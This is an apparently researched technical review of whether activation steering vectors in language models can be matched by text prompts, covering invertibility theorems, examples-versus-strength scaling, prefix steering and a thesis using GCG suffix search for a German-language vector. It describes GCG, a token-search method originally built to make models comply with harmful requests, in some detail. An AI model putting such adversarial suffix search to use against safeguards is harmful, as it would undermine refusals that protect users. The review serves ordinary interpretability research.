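Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three small chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that controls refusal and one that changes the model's persona, with ten test prompts for each. They ran SipIt first on the natural activations and then on the steered ones.

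The following invented example has a vocabulary of three tokens and activations of two numbers. The true first token is "b", and the edit is (0.5, 0.5).

| Candidate token | Its activation | Distance from natural activation (0, 1) | Distance from steered activation (0.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| c | (2, 2) | 2.24 | 1.58 |

SipIt identifies "b" from the natural activation because the distance is zero. No token produces the steered activation, so the algorithm stops without an answer. In all three real models, it recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for every prompt when given steered ones. Batching candidates introduces small numerical errors, so Mishra and colleagues counted a token as a match if its distance was about a tenth of the next best token's.

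At the first position, trying the whole vocabulary covers every reachable activation, however long the prompt, because later tokens can't affect the activation there. But the test assumes that the matching prompt lines up with the original token by token. It doesn't cover adding new text before the user's words, which is how people would normally use such a prompt.

Mishra and colleagues then produced a prompt anyway by taking the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt exactly, and otherwise came close. The unedited model gave its unsteered answer to this text, so text chosen this way reveals nothing about what the vector does.

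They found it surprising that the original prompt remained the nearest even at high strengths. Geometry offers an explanation. If $r$ is the original token's activation and $r_w$ is that of some other token $w$, then $w$ is nearer to the steered activation only if

$$2\lambda\, v\cdot(r_w-r) > \lVert r_w-r\rVert^2$$

In the example, "c" becomes nearer than "b" to the steered activation once the strength exceeds 1.67. But "a" never does, because the direction from "b" to "a" is at right angles to the steering vector. The original prompt can therefore stay nearest even when the steered activation is very far from it. The finding suggests that these vectors point in directions that have little to do with swapping one token for another.

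An appendix describes three less systematic attempts, in which the candidate prompt could have a different length from the original.

- GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, searched for a prompt that would reproduce the steered answers. It typically came up with one that quoted part of the steered answer and asked the model to continue in the same way. The model still didn't give the steered answer, and the activations didn't match.
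- Mishra and colleagues put a whole steered answer into the prompt and told the model to copy it. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model did so word for word, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones.
- In prefix tuning, they placed up to 15 freely adjustable vectors, or soft tokens, before the user's text and optimised them separately for each prompt. This didn't reproduce the steered answers either, and neither did the real tokens nearest to the optimised vectors.

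These experiments were preliminary, so the failures are weak evidence that no prompt would work. The copying result is more useful because the output was identical but the activations still differed, as injectivity predicts for two different contexts. Neither GEPA's prompts nor the copying instruction would help find side effects, because the experimenter supplies the steered answer and the prompt only repeats it.

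### Vectors can reach what text can't

Mishra and colleagues note that the impossibility proof doesn't cover soft tokens. If one can choose every input vector freely, the opposite result holds. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that transformers of the usual design are then almost always surjective, meaning that for every output of the final layer, some sequence of input vectors produces it.

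This is because each part of a layer rescales its input before processing it, so the amount it adds to the activation stays below some bound $M$ however large the input is. If the activation were a single number $x$, the output would be $x+c(x)$, where $c(x)$ lies between $-M$ and $M$ and changes continuously with $x$. This sum is very negative for very negative $x$ and very large for very large $x$, so every output value is produced by some $x$. For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab reach the same conclusion using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The argument can be repeated layer by layer, so it also applies to activations at a middle layer, including steered ones. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this on GPT-2 by finding input vectors whose final activations decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

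The model's layers can therefore compute the steered activations from some input. But text may not be able to supply that input, because it can supply only vectors from a fixed list of embeddings. For this reason, Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to prompts.

Prefix tuning lies between the two cases, because the prefix can be changed but the user's text can't. Matching the activations at 100 positions means satisfying 100 vector equations with only 15 unknown vectors, one for each soft token, so there is probably no exact solution. Reproducing the steered answer is a much weaker requirement, and the failure to meet it may be due to the search.

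### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for steering vectors of any length above zero. Even an edit that changes one coordinate by a billionth almost surely gives an unreachable activation, although the answers would stay the same. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt still returns the original prompt if the disturbance at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of two candidate tokens. An unreachable activation can therefore still belong, for practical purposes, to an ordinary prompt. We can't infer from the impossibility of an exact match whether a vector has a large effect, a small one or none.

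On a real computer, rounding erases a small enough edit. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again. The theorem is about real numbers and doesn't cover this rounding. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this for quantized models, which store their numbers at low precision, but they got similar experimental results with a 4-bit version of Llama.

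The theorem is about activations and doesn't limit behaviour, so it doesn't support the claim in one of the paper's captions that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". When a model always picks the most probable token, different activations can produce the same output, just as 2.7 and 3 both round to 3. If the steered activation makes the model start its answer with "Die", so does every activation in some region around it, and a real prompt may produce one of them.

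The same kind of proof would probably rule out exactly equal next-token probabilities, since these are real-analytic functions of the parameters too. But a difference in the tenth decimal place would have no practical effect, and a comparison of behaviour rates on 50 or 100 answers couldn't detect it. A prompt could therefore still match the probabilities closely and pass the two of the four equivalence tests that compare behaviour.

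Similar behaviour doesn't require nearby activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that some directions may have no first-order effect on the output. Suppose only the first of two coordinates matters. Steering moves the activation from (0, 0) to (5, 0), and a prompt moves it to (5, 12). The prompt matches the steered behaviour exactly, but its activation is 12 away from the steered one, whereas the activation with no prompt is only 5 away. Mishra and colleagues saw this pattern when they put worked examples into the prompt. The behaviour became similar to the steered behaviour while the activations moved further from the steered ones. They conclude that the two methods work differently inside the model, which is a fair reading. The pattern also means that raw distance between activations can be a poor guide to whether a prompt works.

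Whether prompts can come close to steered activations is an open question, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. A set of isolated points can come very close to a target without hitting it, as the fractions 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 do for the square root of 2. A rough count shows that short prompts can't get close to every possible activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates per activation, so getting within a tenth of a ball's radius of every point in the ball takes at least $10^{4096}$ points. Prompts must be about 800 tokens long before there are that many. But a matching prompt only has to get close to particular activations, and the count doesn't show whether a short prompt can do that.

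The difficulty also depends on which positions are edited. Each additional position adds 4,096 numbers to match without making the prompt longer. If the edit changes the activations on the user's text, as it does in the definition Mishra and colleagues use, a suffix can't match it there, because later tokens don't affect earlier ones. A suffix can affect the template tokens that Akar edits, because they come after it.

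## Translating a vector's strength and timing into a prompt

Before we search for a prompt that matches a German steering vector, we have to choose the layer, strength and positions of the edit, including whether it acts once or at every token the model generates. Zhu and Zhu, for example, build a vector at each of nine depths in a model and try each at four strengths, which makes 36 edits for one concept. They keep the edit with the strongest effect among those that preserve at least 80% of the model's score on a test of general ability.

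The meaning of a strength value also depends on how the vector is scaled. Zhu and Zhu scale every vector to length 1 and multiply it by the average length of the activations at that layer, so a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as a typical activation. The raw mean difference, added at strength 1, might be much shorter.

A prompt has no such settings. It passes through every layer and influences the answer only because later positions attend to it. We can't multiply "Answer in German" by 1.5, but we can change the wording or add examples in whole steps. Nobody knows in advance how much a word such as "very" will add, though the effect of adding examples follows a rule for at least some behaviours.

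### Exchanging strength for examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured steering and examples on the same scale in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. For each of five personas, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism, they used 1,000 questions that ask the model whether it would say a certain statement. The persona's answer is "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so saying "Yes" more often doesn't by itself count as adopting the persona. Each example is an earlier question in the chat with the persona's answer filled in.

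They combined up to 128 examples with a difference-of-means vector at many strengths, and recorded the probability $P$ that the model gives the persona's answer to a new question. Their formula for it is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=a\lambda+b+\gamma N^{c}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the persona's answer, $\lambda$ is the strength, and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $b$ gives the log-odds without steering or examples, and $a$ is how much one unit of strength adds. The effect of the examples depends on $\gamma$ and on $c$, which lies between 0 and 1.

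The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat each example as evidence for the persona. If all examples counted equally, this term would grow in proportion to $N$, the number of examples. Earlier work found that the growth slows as examples are added, so they raise $N$ to a power below 1.

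They treat steering as a change in the persona's starting odds. This makes sense if the model represents the persona linearly, meaning that the persona's log-odds equal $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, for some fixed vector $w$ and activation $h$. Adding $\lambda v$ to the activation then adds $\lambda\, w\cdot v$ to the log-odds, whatever the activation was before.

The paper doesn't print the fitted constants, so the following example uses invented ones: $a=2$, $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $c=0.5$.

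| Strength, with no examples | Examples, with no steering | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 36 | 2 | 88% |

In general, strength $\lambda$ has the same effect as $(a\lambda/\gamma)^{1/c}$ examples. With these constants, matching twice the strength takes four times as many examples. The probabilities follow a sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve. Going from strength 0 to 1 adds 10 percentage points, and going from 1 to 2 adds 38. An error of half a unit in the strength could therefore change the probability very little or a great deal, depending on where it falls on the curve.

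Steering and examples also add up. Without steering, it takes 16 examples to reach 50%, and at strength 1 it takes only 4. Bigelow and colleagues call the number of examples at which the probability passes 50% the crossover point. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

$$N^{*}=\left(-\frac{a\lambda+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/c}$$

The number of examples needed to match a given vector strength depends on what the user's text already contains. If the user has included 4 examples, strength 1 raises the log-odds from −2 to 0, and the probability to 50%. Adding the 4-example prompt from the table brings the total to 8 examples, which raises the probability to only 24%. Matching the vector would take 12 new examples instead of 4. So even if the formula is exactly right, a fixed set of examples that matches the vector on an empty chat will be too weak on a chat that already contains examples of the persona.

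### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model. They tested 29 strengths with 25 different example counts, and averaged the results for each of the 725 combinations over 100 random sequences of examples. To test the formula, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas. It was 0.98 and 0.97 in two other models of similar size, and 0.98 in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

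Such high correlations are easier to get here because most of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the formula usually had to predict values between nearby measurements. The probability also stays close to 100% over long stretches of the data. Predicting the crossover points is a harder test, and the correlations there were 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. For traits that the models already tend to show, such as an interest in science, the correlation over all combinations fell to 0.87.

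The formula also stops working at high strengths. In Llama it holds up to about strength 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and up to about 1.5 for the other two personas. Beyond that, the probability drifts towards 50%, which is chance, even with many examples in the chat. Adding more examples of the persona can't reproduce this, because they only raise the probability. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

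The formula helps determine how much text to use when converting a vector into a prompt, but not the content of that text. The examples and the vector both came from questions about a persona the experimenters picked, so the examples can't reveal anything unexpected about the vector.

The number of examples that matches a given strength probably also differs from one behaviour to another. Suppose the vector in the table also adds 1 to the log-odds of a second trait per unit of strength, while $N$ examples add $0.25\sqrt{N}$ to that trait. Matching the vector at strength 2 then takes 16 examples for the first trait and 64 for the second, so no number of these examples matches both. If we choose the number that matches the first trait, the prompt will underestimate the side effect on the second.

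### Similar answers, different internals

The formula describes only the probability of one of two answers. Any two interventions that each add something to the log-odds would fit it, whatever they do to the activations, so the fit doesn't show that steering and examples do the same thing inside the model. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the model carries out the update the formula describes.

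There is more direct evidence that prompting and steering affect a model's activations differently. When Mishra and colleagues added worked examples to a prompt, the answers became more like the steered ones, but the activations moved further from the steered ones. Heyman and Vandeputte measured a prompt's effect on sycophancy and found that it varied from token to token. The same unevenness appeared with other behaviours and models. On their paper's conference page, they describe popular steering methods as "incompatible with what prompting does internally".

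A difference in mechanism may not matter to a user who only wants German answers, but two mechanisms that agree on the tested questions can give different answers to others.

### Replacing an added token with an edit

Zhu and Zhu's theorem about a single attention head shows more precisely what a change of timing involves. Suppose one token has weight 1 and value (1, 0), and the rest of the context has a combined weight of 4 and value (0, 0). If we add a prompt token with weight 3 and value (0, 4), the head's output, the weighted average of the values, becomes (0.125, 1.5).

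Zhu and Zhu get the same output without the new token by editing the first token. They give it the two tokens' combined weight, 4, and their weighted average value, (0.25, 3), so the output is again (0.125, 1.5). Changing only the value would give (0.05, 0.6), because the token would still have too little weight. The edit therefore has to control weight and value separately. This is possible if some change to the activation affects how well the token's key fits the query without changing its value, which is the condition in the theorem.

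The proof holds the query and the other activations fixed, but in a real model an edit at one layer changes the activations at later layers, and the query is different at every new token. Zhu and Zhu bound the error that a new query causes:

$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}}-o_{\text{prompt}}\rVert\le\min\left\{V,\ \frac{V\,(2K+S)}{4\sqrt{d}}\,\rho\right\}$$

Here $V$ is the largest distance between any two tokens' values, $K$ is the distance between the keys of the prompt token and the edited token, $S$ is how far the edit moves the key, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and $\rho$ is the distance from the new query to the nearest query with an exact match. With $d=64$, $K=4$ and $S=8$, the bound is $0.5\,V\rho$. At $\rho=0.1$ it limits the error to 5% of $V$. From $\rho=2$ onwards it adds no information, because two weighted averages of the same values can't be more than $V$ apart.

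A single edit to a layer affects all of its attention heads. Zhu and Zhu show that the edits required to match the prompt at different heads can be incompatible. The model combines the heads' outputs, so their mismatches can cancel, but an edit that matches the prompt exactly may not exist.

The theorem runs from prompt to edit. To go the other way, we can solve the same equations for the prompt token. If steering changes a token's weight from $w$ to $w'$ and its value from $u$ to $u'$, the new token needs

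$$\text{weight } w'-w \quad\text{and}\quad \text{value } \frac{w'u'-wu}{w'-w}$$

For the edit above, this gives weight 3 and value (0, 4). But if the vector had halved the token's weight to 0.5, the new token would need a weight of −0.5, which is impossible because attention weights are always positive. Some other token might still produce the right output for one query, since matching both the weight and the value is sufficient but not necessary. Even when the required weight is positive, there may be no text that supplies a token with that weight and value, because text can produce only isolated points in activation space.

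### Steering once, or at every token

A prompt comes before the answer, whereas ordinary steering often keeps adding the vector while the model writes. Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering adds the vector at the last token of the prompt, and perhaps at the next few, and then stops.

They tested this on four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite and using each of two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and generally reduced accuracy less on general questions or maths problems. In one example, after an edit to only the last prompt token, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and refused. Editing that token could also change the format of a final answer that came after long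 reasoning.

Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or in the text it has already written. If it's mainly the text, a prompt that makes the model open its answer the same way might be enough to match the vector's effect. An answer that opens with "Sorry" is an easy case, since a refusal almost always follows.

A shorter edit needs a different strength. For one attention head, Zhu and Zhu compare a vector added at several positions with strength $\lambda$ and the same vector added only at position $j$ with strength $\beta$. If the edits don't change the attention weights, the outputs are equal when

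$$\beta=\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i w_i}{w_j}$$

where the sum runs over all the steered positions. If two positions have weights 1/4 and 3/4, steering only the first takes four times the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, they compared steering at 128 positions with steering at one, and the strength from this formula gave the smallest average mismatch of those they tried. They still chose strengths for the behavioural tests by experiment, because continued steering also changes what the model writes and so what it reads later.

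Plain instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box. Steering was better for refusal and for giving the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, and that instructions are less effective at overriding such a tendency. If so, a vector that works against a model's tendency may be harder to replace with a simple instruction.

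### What a short edit leaves out

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains vectors to act on only a few prompt tokens. Its experiments use AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers. The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines the concept's presence with relevance and fluency. With ten concepts per model, steering the first two and last two tokens of the prompt scored 0.92 in Gemma-2-9B and 1.16 in Qwen2.5-32B. Vectors trained to act on the whole sequence scored 0.86 and 0.93.

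The three kinds of control differed much more in the damage they did to other abilities. The table shows accuracy on school arithmetic problems under each kind, averaged over 50 concepts.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Prompt asking for the concept | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Vector on the whole sequence | 8.6% | 6.6% |

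A prompt equivalent to the whole-sequence vector would have to ruin the model's arithmetic. An instruction that names the concept doesn't do this, so it would match the listed behaviour but miss a very large side effect. Adding "and get the sums wrong" would probably make the prompt match the vector more closely, but we would only think of adding it after testing the steered model on arithmetic.

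The match can also fail when the user's text opposes the steering. When the same paper added requests to leave the concept out, prompting was the least robust method and whole-sequence vectors at full strength were the most robust, presumably because they keep acting at every token. A prompt that matches a vector on ordinary questions could therefore be a poor substitute when the user makes such a request.

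It isn't clear how easily an existing vector's action can be shortened before looking for a prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* warns that whole-sequence vectors don't convert easily into prompt-only ones, because the best directions differ and the strength has to be chosen again. Zhu and Zhu used the same direction for both and got good results after choosing a new strength. This may be because their directions came from activations at the last prompt token, where the short edit also starts. The shortened vector produces a new steered model, whose side effects may be much milder than those of the original.

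### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

Several methods learn to turn a prompt into steering. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement starts from the change that a prompt makes to each activation. This change would equal a constant steering vector if it always pointed in the same direction and always had the same size. They keep the first assumption as an approximation and drop the second, since the sizes they measured vary so much from token to token. Their edit is

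$$h\leftarrow h+\lambda\,g(h)\,v,\qquad g(h)=\max(0,\ w\cdot h+t)$$

The function $g$ computes a separate strength for each token from that token's activation. Training adjusts $w$, $t$ and $v$ until the edited activations are close to those the prompt produces, and it can use only the cases where the prompt worked. Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method outperforms existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and personas. They also tried training on the prompted answers instead of the activations. This sometimes worked better for behaviours that don't fit the single-direction assumption, although it doesn't force the activations to match.

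These results suggest that a constant vector is far from matching any prompt. Suppose that an instruction pushes the activations along $v$ by 0, 0, 6, 0 and 4 at five successive tokens. The closest constant vector adds 2 at each token, which is too much at three tokens and too little at the other two. It accounts for only 38% of the instruction's effect, measured by the sum of squares. A prompt that matched the constant vector would have to push equally at all five tokens, which instructions don't seem to do. The three tokens where the instruction adds nothing along $v$ are a natural place to look for the vector's side effects, though Heyman and Vandeputte don't test this.

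In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) train a second network to turn an instruction into a steering vector, which they add at every token position. They train the network so that the steered model gives suitable answers, without comparing the model's activations to those the instruction would produce. One version of the network reads only the instruction, so it produces the same vector regardless of the user's text. Another also reads the model's activations on that text. The table compares the two versions' scores on AxBench.

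| | Gemma-2-2B, instructions used in training | Gemma-2-2B, new instructions | Gemma-2-9B, instructions used in training | Gemma-2-9B, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Same vector for every user | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| Vector adapted to the user's text | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |

A vector that stays constant within an answer but changes from one user's text to the next can thus do as well as prompting, at least on familiar instructions. This makes it less certain that good results require token-by-token strengths, though imitating what a prompt does internally still requires them. The vectors we want to convert are fixed, like those in the middle row, which did clearly worse than the instructions they came from. A matching prompt would have to reproduce that weaker performance too.

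Sun and colleagues also trained the simpler network to reproduce existing steering vectors from their instructions, and it steered about as well as the version trained on answers. In principle, one could run such a network on many candidate texts and pick the text whose vector is closest to a given steering vector, though they don't try this. The network would have learned from instructions that name one concept each, so this search might well return a text that names the listed behaviour and omits the vector's other effects.

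## Searching for a matching prompt token by token

Akar took the German steering vector and searched for a short string of tokens that would put the unedited model into nearly the same internal state. With such a string after the user's text, each of four small models answered 26 to 30 of 30 English prompts in German. With the vector itself, Gemma-2-2B answered 27 of 30 in German; it was the only model where Akar measured the vector's effect at the same positions. The thesis also tested refusal, but the match was weaker there and depended on the judge.

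### From the vector to a target

In Gemma-2-2B, the four layers that Akar edits are 10, 14, 18 and 22, each with its own vector. The conversion works as follows.

1. Run the user's prompt through the model without a suffix. At every template token between the user's text and the answer, add each layer's vector, multiplied by the strength.
2. Record the activations at those tokens in the four layers. These are the target.
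3. Put a candidate suffix after the user's text, run the unedited model, and compare its activations at the same tokens with the target.

The loss is the total squared distance:

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\left\lVert a_{\ell,p}(x\,\Vert\, s)-t_{\ell,p}\right\rVert^2$$

Here $a_{\ell,p}(x\,\Vert\, s)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and template token $p$ when suffix $s$ follows prompt $x$, and $t_{\ell,p}$ is the target. An exact match is almost surely impossible, so the aim is to make the loss small.

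Akar uses the template tokens because they come directly before the answer and are the same for every prompt, while the answer's own tokens change from run to run.

We can work out what the loss would be with no suffix. If each target is the ordinary activation plus $\alpha v_\ell$, every template token is off by exactly $\alpha v_\ell$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\varnothing)=\alpha^2 P\sum_\ell\lVert v_\ell\rVert^2$$

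where $P$ is the number of template tokens. The made-up vector (3, 0, 1) has a squared length of 10, so at strength 2, with five template tokens and one layer, the loss is 200. A suffix with a loss of 150 would close a quarter of that gap. Akar plots the loss relative to its value at the start of the search, when the suffix is a row of x's, so the plots don't show how much better a suffix is than nothing.

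It's also not quite clear which steered model the target came from. Akar describes building the target one layer at a time. If each layer had its own run, the target at layer 22 leaves out the effects of the edits at layers 10, 14 and 18. But Akar made all four edits together when measuring the vector's success rate. The target for the suffixes may therefore have been a somewhat different state from the one that produced the score of 27 of 30.

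### Swapping one token at a time

Gradient descent changes numbers in small steps, so it can't be applied directly to tokens, which are discrete. Akar therefore uses Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed to find suffixes that make models comply with harmful requests. Melamed and colleagues trace the idea back to HotFlip, a method that used gradients to choose character swaps that would fool a text classifier.

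GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one suffix position. Replacing token $u$ there with token $w$ changes the loss by approximately

$$(e_w-e_u)\cdot g$$

where $e_u$ and $e_w$ are the two tokens' embeddings. In each round, the algorithm uses this estimate to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens at every position. It then makes 512 candidate suffixes, each with one random position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all of them and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.

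In this invented example, the current token has embedding (1, 0) and the gradient is (2, −1).

| New token | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | −2 | −1.5 |
| b | (1, 3) | −3 | +0.5 |
| c | (3, 1) | +3 | +4 |

Token b has the best estimated loss, but token a has a lower actual loss. The estimate is linear, so it is unreliable for a token like b, whose embedding is far from the current token's.

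Akar starts from 20 tokens, all "x", and runs 250 rounds, computing the loss for 128,000 candidates per prompt. Each round tests at most a tenth of the 5,120 swaps on the shortlists, so the result depends on the random draws. The search changes one token at a time, so it can also miss pairs of tokens that only help together.

Akar tried suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, with five random seeds each. Longer suffixes could do better, but beyond 20 tokens the improvement was small for the extra computing time.

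Some of the 20 tokens probably do nothing. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a similar search to find ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, a purely pretrained model, produce a particular sentence. They then deleted tokens for as long as the output stayed the same, which shortened 73% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. They suggest that the prompts contain unnecessary tokens because the search has to fill a fixed number of places. Of the tokens that remained, 76% had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged, but almost any replacement for the last token changed the output. The last token may matter less in a chat model, where template tokens separate the suffix from the answer.

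### German answers to 30 prompts

Akar ran a separate search for each of 30 English prompts from Dolly, none of which had been used to make the vector. An answer counted as German if a language-detection program classified it as German and it didn't just repeat phrases. The table shows the number of German answers out of 30, at strength 2, for searches that began with a row of x's and for those that began with a readable instruction.

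| Model | Started from "x x … x" | Started from "Please answer in German" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 (86.7%) | 26 (86.7%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29 (96.7%) | 27 (90.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 (96.7%) | 28 (93.3%) |

Akar concludes that the starting text makes essentially no difference. But three of the four models had almost no room to improve, and a finer measure might show a difference. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues used GCG to match the output distributions of 100 ordinary prompts. In 90% of comparisons, searches that began with GPT-4's guess at the prompt ended with a lower KL divergence than those that began with arbitrary tokens.

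On Gemma-2-2B, the suffixes got 26 German answers and the vector got 27, a difference of one prompt. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars, which assume a normal distribution, are too narrow for tests this small. At 30 of 30 they even have zero width. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail data. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is

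$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 95% for a score of 26 out of 30, and from 74% to 97% for 27 out of 30. Llama's perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 89%.

The totals also don't show whether the suffix and the vector failed on the same prompts. The suffix failed on four and the vector on three. If these overlap completely, the two methods agree on 29 of the 30 prompts, and the paired formula in Bowyer and colleagues gives a margin of about 7 percentage points on the difference between the two rates. If they don't overlap at all, the methods agree on only 23 prompts, and the margin is about 18 points. Both margins are probably too narrow, since the formula relies on the normal approximation.

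The scores for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B may be slightly too high, because Akar chose strength 2 after comparing nine strengths on the same 30 prompts. A repeat with five seeds on Gemma also favoured strength 2, but most of the other results come from one seed. At strength 1, the suffixes produced 16 German answers on Gemma and 24 on Qwen. Running Gemma in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised its count from 16 to 21, which Akar considers within the variation between seeds.

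Akar also built a second vector from pairs that had the same English question and differed only in the language of the answer, so it shouldn't contain anything that comes from the question being in German. Suffixes for the two vectors did about equally well at strength 1. They each produced 16 German answers on Gemma, and 24 and 25 on Qwen3-1.7B. The two vectors could still have different side effects, which a count of German answers wouldn't show.

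### Other things to match

GCG normally searches for a suffix that makes the answer begin with a fixed string. Akar tried this with "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). This produced 11 German answers on Gemma-2-2B and 25 on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 26 and 29 when matching activations. Akar tried only one string and notes that others might work better. The string also comes from the vector's label, so this search can't reveal the vector's side effects.

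Akar also compared the squared distance with the loss from an earlier method called SSR, which looks only at the angle between the activation $h_\ell$ and the steering vector:

$$\sum_\ell\left(c_\ell-\cos(h_\ell,v_\ell)\right)^2$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the search's target cosine. On Gemma, this produced 12 German answers when applied to the last template token, as in the original method, and 16 when applied to all the template tokens.

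Many different activations have the same cosine with the steering vector. With the made-up vector (3, 0, 1) at strength 2, the activation (0, 2, 1) has the target (6, 2, 3). The activations (12, 4, 6) and (6, −2, 3) are at distances 7 and 4 from the target, but they make the same angle with the vector as the target does, so either would satisfy SSR's objective. A suffix found this way could change the second coordinate, which the vector doesn't change, and so add side effects that the vector doesn't have. The squared distance to the target penalises such changes.

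The comparison may also have put SSR at a disadvantage. Akar lists SSR at a strength of 2. If 2 was also the target cosine, no activation could reach the target, because cosines lie between −1 and 1.

A further option, which Akar didn't test, is to match the steered model's answers. Melamed and colleagues sample answers $d_1,\dots,d_n$ from the original prompt and search for a prompt $p$ that minimises

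$$-\sum_{i}\log \Pr(d_i\mid p)$$

This is equivalent to minimising the estimated KL divergence, because the other term in the estimate doesn't depend on $p$. To convert a steering vector, you would sample the answers from the steered model instead. The loss would then include effects that appear late in an answer, and it would work for vectors that act at every generated token. It would take more computing time, because the model would have to process whole answers for every candidate.

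### Suffixes that aren't words

Akar tested how much the restriction to real tokens matters by replacing the 20 tokens with a soft suffix of 20 freely adjustable vectors and minimising the same loss by gradient descent. The table shows the number of German answers out of 30.

| Model | Strength | Real tokens | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 16 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 26 | 28 |
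| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 24 | 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 29 | 21 |

At strength 1, the soft suffix does much better on Gemma. Akar concludes that the limited choice of tokens is holding the search back.

Mishra and colleagues tried up to 15 soft tokens without success, but their steering also covered the user's text. Akar's target is much smaller. If a template has five tokens after the user's text, the target is 20 vectors, five in each of four layers, and the soft suffix has 20 adjustable vectors.

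At strength 2 on Qwen3-1.7B, the soft suffix does worse than real tokens because many of its answers are empty. Akar suggests that the vector is so strong there that it pushes activations to values the model can't handle. According to the thesis, soft suffixes reach a lower loss than any suffix of real tokens, so their activations are closer to the steered ones. The steered Qwen model might therefore also give many empty answers, but Akar measured the vector's own success rate only on Gemma. If the steered Qwen model answers in German 70% of the time, the soft suffix is the better match, and the real tokens score 97% because their activations aren't close enough to the steered ones to cause the same breakdown. Running the steered Qwen model on the same 30 prompts would settle this.

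Akar then tried to turn the soft suffixes into text by replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding. None of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer.

One likely reason is that rounding each vector separately lets the errors add up. Suppose three numbers have to sum to 5 and the vocabulary contains only 1 and 2. A soft solution is 1.67 three times, which rounds to 2, 2 and 2, for a sum of 6. A search that checks the total after each swap can find 2, 2 and 1, which works. Akar describes another method, PEZ, but doesn't test it. PEZ rounds to real tokens at every step of the optimisation and uses the gradient at the rounded point.

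### One suffix for many prompts

A suffix that works for only one prompt is a poor replacement for a steering vector, which applies to any prompt. It may also depend on details of that prompt. Akar therefore searched for a single suffix using the summed loss on 20 prompts, and tested it on 30 others. The last column gives the suffix's success on other models, measured on the 20 prompts from the search.

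| Model used in the search | 20 search prompts | 30 new prompts | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0% | 73.3% | Gemma-1.1-2B: 65.0%; Gemma-2-9B: 5.0% |
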